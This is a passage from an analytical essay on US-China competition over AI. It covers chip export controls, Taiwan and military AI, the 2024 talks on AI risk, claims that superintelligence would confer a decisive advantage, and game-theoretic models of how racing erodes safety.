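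Many people nevertheless took 2027 for an invasion date. In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies said that Chinese leaders did not plan to invade that year and had no fixed timeline for unification. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, points out that this contradicts the popular reading of Burns's remark, although it is consistent with what he said. Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) contrasts it with the Pentagon's view that China is preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. Both assessments can be right, because the Pentagon was estimating China's military capabilities and the agencies were estimating its leaders' intentions. American planners prepare for what China could do, because leaders can change their minds in weeks, while ships and missiles take years to build.

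A Chinese hacking campaign known as Volt Typhoon alarmed Washington more directly, because it reached the United States itself. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that China had placed malware in American critical infrastructure, threatening water systems, electricity and pipelines. A spy would have little reason to break into a water company. The Department of Defense infers from the targets that the hackers probably wanted to weaken American support for Taiwan in a war. It estimates that a Chinese cyberattack could shut down infrastructure such as a natural gas pipeline for days or weeks. It also acknowledges that hackers can use the same access for spying or sabotage, so finding malware doesn't prove that anyone has decided to carry out sabotage.

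Chinese leaders had their own evidence of hostile intent. In 2024 the United States deployed mid-range and anti-ship missile systems to the Philippines, sold more arms to Taiwan and worked more closely with Japan and South Korea. The department reports that Beijing sees these alliances as a constraint on China and believes both American parties want to contain it. That is an American reading of Chinese thinking, but Xi made a similar complaint to Biden in November 2023. He told Biden to "stop arming Taiwan" and called the stifling of China's technological progress a move to contain the country, according to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Beijing could see the chip controls and the missiles as part of the same campaign, since both would weaken China in a fight over Taiwan.

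Each government describes its own preparations as defensive. The department's preface says the United States does not want to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China". China calls its military strategy "active defence", although the department points out that this allows China to strike first once a conflict is under way. As in any security dilemma, each government judges the other far more by its weapons than by such assurances.

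### What both militaries expect from AI

Chinese military writers expect future wars to be "intelligentized", meaning that armed forces will use AI in everything from reconnaissance to command. They see this as a third stage, after the adoption of machines and then of computer networks. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024), testimony to a congressional commission, says that Beijing considers these stages necessary to keep up with changes in military technology.

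Some Chinese officers hope to overtake their competitors, not just keep up with them. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, a former official of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to do so, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. The idea appeals to a military that is behind in older technologies because a new technology might make its rival's advantages matter less. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, quote a theorist who expected *Star Wars* to "become a reality". They also caution that such writings are not official policy, and that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had not yet agreed on a definition of intelligentization, let alone a plan for it. Other Chinese military authors worry about unreliable data, loss of human control and accidental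 escalation.

Since 2021, PLA writings have described a "core operational concept" called multi-domain precision warfare. Sensors on satellites, ships and aircraft would feed data into a shared network, and AI would help commanders quickly find weak points in the American military's network. They would then attack those points with whichever forces were best placed.

The Department of Defense calls advanced chips the "implied foundation" of this ambition and reports that China was still behind the West in the most advanced GPUs in 2024. This supports Sullivan's argument that chips matter for national security. But the department is inferring what the PLA will need from what the PLA hopes to build, and many weapons work well with older chips.

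The Pentagon had been planning for this kind of war for years. In 2014 it announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to use robotics, autonomous systems and other new technology to make up for the growth of rival forces. The Hoover Institution found that the strategy influenced the PLA's own priorities for military innovation. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones quickly, largely to counter the size of China's forces. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, has included thousands of low-cost air and sea drones in his plans for deterring an attack on Taiwan, according to The Washington Times (2026).

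In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon argues that AI would be indispensable for defending against a large missile and drone attack. China could fire at least ten times as many missiles and drones at Taiwan, Okinawa or Guam as Iran fired at Israel in 2024. If hundreds or thousands arrived almost at once, human commanders could not assign interceptors to targets in time. AI may not be indispensable against small attacks. O'Hanlon also expects it to help analyse satellite images and coordinate swarms of drones.

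Officials who fear a war worry about even a small lead in commercial AI, especially when the same companies and chips could supply the military. A fleet whose software is too slow during a missile attack may not get another chance, whereas a company with slightly slower software loses some customers and can try again the next year.

Neither side feels comfortably ahead, which may give both a reason to hurry. The department says the PLA regards itself as the weaker of the two militaries. But Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that the Pentagon's bureaucracy, Congress and the large defence contractors were slowing the US military's adoption of AI, and that the PLA was better placed to adopt it quickly and on a large scale.

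### Why neither side can check

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles. Sullivan, in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), explains why AI is harder to verify. Inspectors can detect signs of missiles and warheads, but they cannot count algorithms in the same way or easily discover everything an algorithm can do. The line between civilian and military use is also less clear than for nuclear technology, where inspectors have long experience telling a power programme from a weapons programme.

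The way each country develops AI adds to the problem. China's policy of military-civil fusion uses conferences, research funds and state laboratories to bring private companies' advances into the PLA. In the United States, many competing companies lead development and sell to both civilian and military customers. An outsider watching either country's data centres would see the buildings and their electricity use, but not what the computers were doing.

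According to R. David Edelman, also writing for Brookings, this uncertainty left serious defence officials in both Washington and Beijing in about 2020 with "a suspicion bordering on conviction" that the other side was putting AI in or very near control of its nuclear arsenal. They suspected this even though it was widely understood that the AI of the time was unreliable, biased and hard to explain. Edelman compares their fear to an AI model's hallucination. The officials combined the real faults of a new technology with the worst plausible motives of a rival, and the result was so frightening that they felt they had to plan for it. Edelman names no officials and does not describe their plans, so we cannot tell from his account how far the suspicion changed policy.

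The idea had some basis, however. China has been developing the ability to launch its own missiles before incoming ones land. The US Department of Defense says China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Chinese leaders would have very little time to decide, so a nervous foreign observer might conclude that they would let a machine do part of the work. The United States can also launch on warning, so a Chinese observer could reach the same conclusion about Washington.

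### Taiwan's chip factories

TSMC's factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Taiwan, the place the United States and China are most likely to fight over, therefore also supplies the technology both expect to need in that fight. According to a US intelligence assessment reported by Taiwan News, a war between China and Taiwan would disrupt American access to semiconductors and could be very costly for the United States even if it stayed out.

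China could not expect to gain this supply by capturing the factories. They depend on Dutch lithography machines, American and Japanese equipment, and a steady flow of spare parts, software and chemicals from abroad. Even if the factories survived an invasion, foreign governments could shut them down by cutting off these imports. War would probably deprive both sides of the chips. This gives the United States another reason to protect Taiwan, and it gave China a reason to leave the island alone as long as Chinese companies could buy its best chips.

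The export controls gave China less reason for restraint. Ryan Hass, another contributor to the Brookings collection, argues that by cutting off China's access to the best chips in advance, the Biden administration lost the ability to threaten to do so if Beijing attacked Taiwan.

The loss of leverage is only partial. Chinese manufacturers still buy large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan, and a war would bring sanctions, blocked shipping and other harms Beijing would want to avoid. Washington has subsidised TSMC factories in Arizona, which would reduce the damage to the American economy if Taiwan's supply stopped. But the less the United States depends on Taiwan, the more Beijing may doubt that Washington would fight for the island.

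### Could withholding chips cause a war, as the oil embargo did in 1941?

Some critics fear that the controls could themselves provoke a war, and cite Japan as a precedent. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect stopped selling it oil. Japan had bought most of its oil from America and had reserves for about two years at most. Its leaders could give up their conquests, wait for the navy to run out of fuel, or seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies while they still had the strength. They chose the oilfields, and attacked Pearl Harbor that December to keep the American fleet from interfering.

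Nathan Labenz put this comparison to Sullivan on The Cognitive Revolution in 2025. He suggested that Chinese leaders might well feel they were in a similar position, since so many people were calling chips the new oil.

Sullivan replied that people who say the chip controls could drive China to war also tend to say the controls don't work, and he saw a "pretty deep tension" between the two claims. A government is unlikely to go to war over a shortage it expects to overcome, and he thought Beijing expected to overcome this one. He had seen no sign that Beijing had decided it must fight over the controls. He also said that refusing to sell the most advanced chips was very different from a full oil embargo. He added that China restricts exports too, and that nobody argues this will drive the United States to attack.

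The differences between chips and oil support him. Ships burn oil and need more, but a chip works for years. China can make chips, although not the best ones, while Japan had very little oil of its own. Japan could also get what it needed by conquest, whereas an invasion of Taiwan would probably cut off the supply. Japan attacked less than five months after the embargo began, but more than three years after the October 2022 rule, US intelligence agencies still saw no Chinese plan to invade Taiwan in 2027.

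Sullivan's point about inconsistency is weaker, because it applies only to people who hold both beliefs. Labenz expected the controls to limit Chinese AI in important ways, at least in the short term, so he could make the comparison without contradicting himself. The argument is also awkward for defenders of the controls. If the controls hurt China too little to provoke it, they aren't achieving much. If they worked as well as Sullivan hoped, and Chinese leaders came to share his view that frontier AI could transform national security, China's position would look more like Japan's.

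His answer also doesn't address whether the controls make war more likely without anyone deciding to fight over chips. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that a cornered China will look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. More Chinese exercises there would increase the chance of a collision or a misread signal. Beijing might also take greater risks over Taiwan if, as Hass argues, it had less to lose.

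Even a small increase in the risk of war could cancel the military benefit of the controls. Suppose a war would do the United States 50 units of harm if it won and 100 if it lost, and that without the controls it would have an even chance of winning. The average harm from a war is then 75, and with a 10% chance of war, the expected harm is 7.5. Now suppose the controls raise America's chance of winning to 60%, which lowers the average harm from a war to 70. If they also raise the chance of war to about 10.7%, the expected harm is again 7.5, so an increase of less than one percentage point is enough to cancel the benefit.

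These numbers are invented, but the result reflects Sullivan's own belief that a war over Taiwan would be catastrophic whoever won. When even the winner would suffer heavy losses, preventing a war matters more than improving the odds of winning it. The controls might also help prevent a war, since weaker military AI could make Chinese leaders less confident of success and so less willing to attack. Nobody knows which effect is larger. China has not gone to war over chips, which is reassuring but doesn't settle the question.

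### The first talks on AI risk

After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, Beijing broke off several regular contacts between the two militaries. Biden and Xi agreed to restore them when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. They also agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers the AI talks in one sentence, which mentions the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement on talks a "modest deliverable" and said their form and content were unclear.

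According to the Chinese account, Xi warned against a "zero-sum mentality" and said China had no plan to surpass or unseat the United States, while Biden said Washington did not seek to contain China. But Biden insisted that the United States would not let its technology be used against it, and Xi asked him to lift the restrictions.

The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, a key architect of the chip controls, led the American delegation with Seth Center of the State Department. The *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (Watson, 2024) lists American participants from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce, and Chinese participants from agencies responsible for foreign affairs, science, economic planning, industry and the internet. It lists no defence ministry for either side, although military AI was one of the main reasons each feared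 the other.

The talks soon ran into the dispute over chips. Keaten and Chan (2024) report in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that the American delegation complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and that Beijing took a "stern stance" against American restrictions and pressure. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the Chinese statement, found "very limited consensus" and no agreement. Sullivan later conceded that the meeting had produced no significant results, but said it had identified critical risks that needed more work.

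The one concrete agreement came in Lima on 16 November 2024, at Biden and Xi's last meeting as presidents. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

That first sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, Sullivan writes, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China's agreement meant openly differing from Moscow. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a similar declaration in Seoul. Sullivan would not say what had changed Beijing's mind. He saw no imminent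 risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, but he was concerned about the longer-term danger if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" about either technology.

The statement's wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although Patricia Kim of Brookings describes it as a pledge to exclude AI from nuclear command and control systems. AI could still detect a launch, judge whether it was real and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to decide, and little information except what the system provided, would control the decision only in a very limited sense. The statement also includes no way to check whether either side is complying.

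The promise still addressed the suspicion that Edelman had found in both capitals. Beijing's willingness to differ from Russia also gives it some weight, since China would have had little reason to do so for an empty gesture. Experts outside government had kept talking when official contact stopped, which helped each side understand what the other was doing, and diplomats then turned the common ground into a public commitment. Edelman thinks this method could work for other technologies.

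The Lima statement led to little on the military side. The PLA refused a meeting with the US defence secretary that same month, according to the Department of Defense. China had already suspended its regular arms control consultations with Washington that year, and it has cited American policy on Taiwan as one reason for refusing serious talks on preventing an accidental nuclear war.

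## From 2023: the claim that superintelligence would decide the contest

A government that fears a war over Taiwan has good reason to want better military AI than its rival, but it could live with being slightly behind. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a stronger claim spread in Washington that whichever country built superintelligence first would win the contest for good. Anyone who accepts this claim will see leadership in AI as literally a matter of survival. In a stag hunt, a government that accepts it can reasonably hold back only if it trusts its rival almost completely.

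### The argument and the people who made it

According to the argument, AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, which will speed up progress. The first country to build such systems will speed up first, so a small lead will grow into a large one. A large enough lead will give it a "decisive strategic advantage", the power to impose its will on all rivals. On this view, even a close second place is fatal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. The Cairo Review points out that Bostrom was comparing open and secretive ways of developing AI, not writing about rivalry between great powers.

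Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series Situational Awareness. He expected billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thought a lead of one to three years could then be decisive, or even a few months if progress was fast enough.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to protect its AI labs from spies, build its data centres at home and aim for a lead of about two years. The country could then use some of that lead for safety, for instance by pausing for six months at a critical moment. He dismissed an early safety treaty as "fanciful", because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it. Once an American victory was certain, he wanted Washington to offer Beijing a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not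 to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar strategy that October, in which a coalition of democracies would take the lead. The same year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the need to beat China to superhuman intelligence as a rare belief that Trump and Biden shared.

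### Whether a small lead would grow

AI already does much of the work of building AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the role of coding agents as arguably an early stage of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI helps build better AI, which then builds the next generation even faster. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, more than half of the AI experts gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

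Programming is only part of research, however. Labs also have to choose experiments and wait for their computers to run them, so a lab in which AI writes 90% of the code doesn't progress ten times as fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a lab needs four times as much compute to do research twice as fast. In Gan's model, going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. That figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is an illustration rather than an estimate.

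In the same scenario, a small lead could grow. Progress accelerates so much that AI takes about 15 months to get halfway along Gan's scale of capability and only 3 months to cover the rest. Suppose a rival follows the same path three months behind. When the rival starts, the leader has covered only about 4% of the scale. When the leader finishes, the rival is about halfway, so the gap in capability is twelve times as large even though the delay is still three months.

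But the rival will finish three months later, so the lead is decisive only if the leader does something irreversible in the meantime. The rival might catch up sooner by copying or stealing. Aschenbrenner himself thought Chinese spies could easily get into American labs, and that someone could explain the most valuable algorithms in a one-hour call. He concluded that the labs needed far better security, but if theft is that easy, a lead is also less likely to last.

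Chinese developers have so far stayed close behind American ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, judged in late 2025 that China was behind in AI, but not by years. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Wang expected that if American labs reached superintelligence, Chinese labs would soon follow.

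This record counts against a lasting American monopoly, but it can't rule out a brief one. It comes from a period when people still did most AI research and a lag of a few months mattered much less than it would near the end of Gan's scenario. Followers have also been able to study rivals' published models. If the leading companies keep their strongest systems to themselves, as The Cairo Review expects, catching up could become harder.

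### What the leader could do with it

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. He puts the losses at 292 people and 31 tanks for the coalition, and at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks for Iraq. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and says superintelligence might produce such a lead much faster.

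But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the United States had spent decades developing and building its equipment. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would overcome both obstacles. Robot factories would mass-produce new weapons. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and interceptors would stop any remaining missiles.

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts his argument that an opponent could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. The attack would also have to be almost perfect. China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2024, so a method that destroyed 99% of them would leave about six, enough to kill millions of people. To order such an attack, an American president would need extraordinary confidence in weapons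 that had never been used. The paper replies that people guessing what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a reason to be less certain, but it doesn't support Aschenbrenner's confidence any more than Fearon's.

The history of the atomic bomb also casts doubt on the idea that coming second is fatal. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute writes that the race for the bomb mattered in the Second World War, but that it is less clear how much coming second mattered in the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States and remained a superpower for four decades. The comparison is imperfect, because having one bomb did not make the next one much easier to invent, whereas better AI would speed up AI research. Still, the bomb's history shows that a monopoly on a powerful weapon need not settle a rivalry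 if the country that holds it is unwilling to use it.

Belief in a decisive advantage could be dangerous even if it is false. If Beijing thought American companies were close to superintelligence, it might attack their data centres, or move against the factories in Taiwan that supply their chips. Washington would have the same incentive if China were ahead. The Cairo Review warns that neither side would know how close the other was, and Aschenbrenner expected the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous". Leaders might still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, or hesitate to attack a nuclear power over what looked like ordinary computing. But such complacency would also make them less careful about losing control of the technology.

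### A model of trading safety for speed

A simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a larger lead allows greater safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

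A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a working AI first, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Officials could come close to that second view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare that view to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that governments might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

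Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − 0.2. Its chance of success is then about *s* − 0.2, which is also what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader therefore stays ahead as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − 0.2, so *s* can be no higher than 0.2/*e*.

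With an enmity of 1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.2 without being overtaken, so the risk of disaster is 80%. If it chose 0.5, its rival would drop to just under 0.3 and win, preferring a 30% chance of success to certain defeat. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.4, and the risk falls to 60%. The rival could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because the leader's 40% chance of success is worth 0.2 to the rival. With an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

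In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Within this model, Aschenbrenner is right that a longer lead helps. But halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead, and a country that gets further ahead by frightening its rival may end up no safer.

The model's formulas also give the average risk for two teams with random capabilities between 0 and 1. Enmity between the teams raises the risk regardless of what they know.

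| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest here because a team that doesn't know it is weak has less reason to take risks. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, the risk rises from 50% to 80%. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, which presents a later version of the model, qualifies the finding about ignorance. Two teams may be more careful if they learn that they are far apart, but may cut more corners if they learn that they are close. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to bring victory. Persuading governments that a few months could decide the contest is therefore dangerous in itself.

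Real governments can change their level of safety over time, and some safety work makes AI more useful as well as less dangerous. But more recent models also show that a serious risk may not be enough to stop a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which each player is either always safe or always unsafe. An unsafe player that avoids disaster gets about twice the payoff against a safe opponent that it would get if both were safe. If being unsafe carries a risk of disaster below about 51.5%, the only stable outcome is for both players to be unsafe, while above about 92% it is for both to be safe. Between those levels either outcome can last, and the result depends on what each player expects of the other.

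*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed continuously. They are more likely to hold back when the danger is high, safety research moves quickly and they care more about the future. But a race remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI does, so technical progress on safety would not remove the need for an agreement.

### The coalition of democracies

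Hostility is the main difficulty with the "entente strategy" that Amodei describes in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and share AI's benefits with a growing number of countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. This would isolate its worst adversaries until their best choice was to accept the same bargain and "give up competing with democracies".

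Nathan Labenz told Jake Sullivan on The Cognitive Revolution that this offer "basically reads like regime change". Amodei does not propose overthrowing the Chinese Communist Party, and the phrase could mean only that China should stop challenging democracies abroad. But he goes further elsewhere in the essay, where he hopes for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He also wants democracies to win an information war against autocracies, and imagines giving dissidents an AI adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. Transformer interprets the offer as requiring authoritarian countries to become liberal democracies. That would mean demanding that the Party surrender power, when its first concern is to keep it.

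The physicist Max Tegmark reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some supporters privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He thinks it would damage American national security whatever one's ethical or political preferences. Under Aschenbrenner's milder-sounding offer to leave China's government alone, Washington would make that promise only after gaining the power to break it. Beijing could not enforce the promise, so it would have good reason to try to prevent an American victory.

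Sullivan rejected the aim, saying "Our job should not be to shape China's government," and he did not expect the competition to end with one side winning. He wanted what he called managed competition, with enough diplomacy to keep it from becoming a war, but he also wanted the United States to reach AGI first. When Labenz asked whether both countries would have to renounce strategic dominance, Sullivan said it was too soon for explicit declarations and that some uncertainty was manageable. He insisted, however, that no other country should become so advanced that it could put the United States at risk and leave it helpless.

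China could reasonably insist on the same thing. Both countries can have that security only if neither gains a decisive advantage. Sullivan's hope of lasting coexistence therefore depends on the strongest claim about superintelligence being wrong, or on both governments holding back before they find out whether it is true. His ambiguity may be good diplomacy, but it also lets Beijing assume the worst.

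Amodei's views have changed. In 2017, he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to The Cairo Review. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder. That condition addresses a weakness in the case for an American monopoly, since a president who controlled superintelligence could also use it against opponents at home.

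### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The case for racing is much weaker if China isn't trying to build superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner accepted in 2024 that Beijing had not yet "woken up" to AGI, but expected it to do so as the technology improved. He compared China to Google, which had looked far behind when ChatGPT appeared and was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, argues that Americans have mistaken their own ideas for China's. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, his paper on the subject, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A co-author of another of his papers sets out much of the evidence in Transformer. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or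 superintelligence. It concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, partly to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to steam engines and electricity, which transformed every economy that adopted them without giving one country permanent control.

The Chinese government had also made no concerted effort to concentrate the country's compute, which a state programme to build AGI would probably need to do. Some Chinese scientists favour a different route to AGI from many American developers, who expect to reach it mainly by adding compute to language models. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think AGI will need a body to act in the physical world.

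But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The national five-year plan released in March 2026 promised to "explore development paths" for it, although the wording commits the government to very little. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also cites an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Even so, the paper, published a year after that report, found that China was not obviously speaking or acting in public as if it meant to build superintelligence first.

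China's lower spending is harder to interpret. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese companies may care less about AGI, but they also have less money and fewer advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make no sense for them to bet everything on compute. We can't infer from their behaviour under these limits what they would do without them. A secret state programme would not appear in public plans, although a very large one would be hard to hide.

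On this evidence, some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, but their government has not organised a national race to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the government so far, but Aschenbrenner could still be right about what it will do later. American policy may influence which of them turns out to be right, because Beijing could feel threatened by a government seeking a decisive advantage even if it does not believe in such an advantage itself. Samm Sacks, who had criticised the reversal over ZTE, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that began by announcing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

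### Who gained from the race story

American technology companies have often used the fear of losing to China to ask for money, contracts or lighter regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.

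Alexandr Wang's company Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that America must win "the AI War". Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan, and cited the rivalry as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest. Soon after publishing his essays, he started a hedge fund, which grew to more than $1.5 billion and invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

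Transformer, which collected these examples, has a stake in the subject. The article discloses that the publication's main funder has close links with Anthropic and also supported research groups that shaped the chip controls. The article is based on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it doesn't independently confirm his view.

A warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to profit, and some of these people surely believed what they said. The companies also drew opposite conclusions from the same story. Anthropic wanted strict controls on chips, while Nvidia said America would win by selling its technology to the world. Lobbying therefore can't explain everything Washington did, and officials also had to consider Chinese hacking, military growth and threats to Taiwan. Ó hÉigeartaigh's charge is most convincing when applied to the claim that China is racing to superintelligence,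 because the evidence for that claim was thin and the people repeating it often stood to gain.

### What racing does to safety rules at home

*Behind the Curtain* also says that Washington has little interest in regulating AI because of the belief that America must beat China. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing the race. The ban did not become law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, calls this kind of bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". It argues that giving up safety rules would make the country safer only if the lead lasted, the rules really slowed companies down, and the extra speed did more good than the lost protection did harm.

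Abiri rejects all three assumptions, arguing that rivals catch up within months and that clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty. Weaker oversight also makes it easier for criminals and hostile states to use AI for cyberattacks, propaganda or biological weapons, and for companies to release systems they can't control. If every country weakens oversight to get ahead, all of them become more vulnerable and none gains a lasting lead.

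The argument is strongest for rules that barely delay developers, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA. It is weaker for rules that would delay a frontier model, because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental standards, and a few months could matter a lot if progress suddenly accelerated. But even Aschenbrenner wanted strict security at AI labs. A rule that stopped China from stealing a model could protect the American lead more than ignoring the rule to save time would.

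Competition among American companies might be enough to cause a dangerous race even without China. Gan's model has three labs and no foreign government. Each lab gains from getting ahead but bears only part of the extra danger. The labs finish in 18 months when they race and in 69 months under a common limit on the compute they devote to making AI more capable. Under the scenario's pessimistic assumptions, the chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the common limit. Making every lab spend a quarter of its compute on safety research, without limiting speed, would reduce the 75% chance only to 53.6%.

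On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the audits to reduce some risks but not to slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by going faster. If all the labs published their discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would then slow down by themselves. But publication would also give China the discoveries, so a US government determined to keep its lead would be unlikely to allow it.

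## 2025 and 2026: both governments use controls as bargaining tools

To protect the US lead in AI, the Biden administration tried to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, it introduced a rule requiring licences for AI chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. Over the next eighteen months, Washington and Beijing repeatedly imposed controls, suspended them and traded them against each other, often in the same talks that dealt with tariffs and farm goods.

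### The worldwide chip rule and the H20

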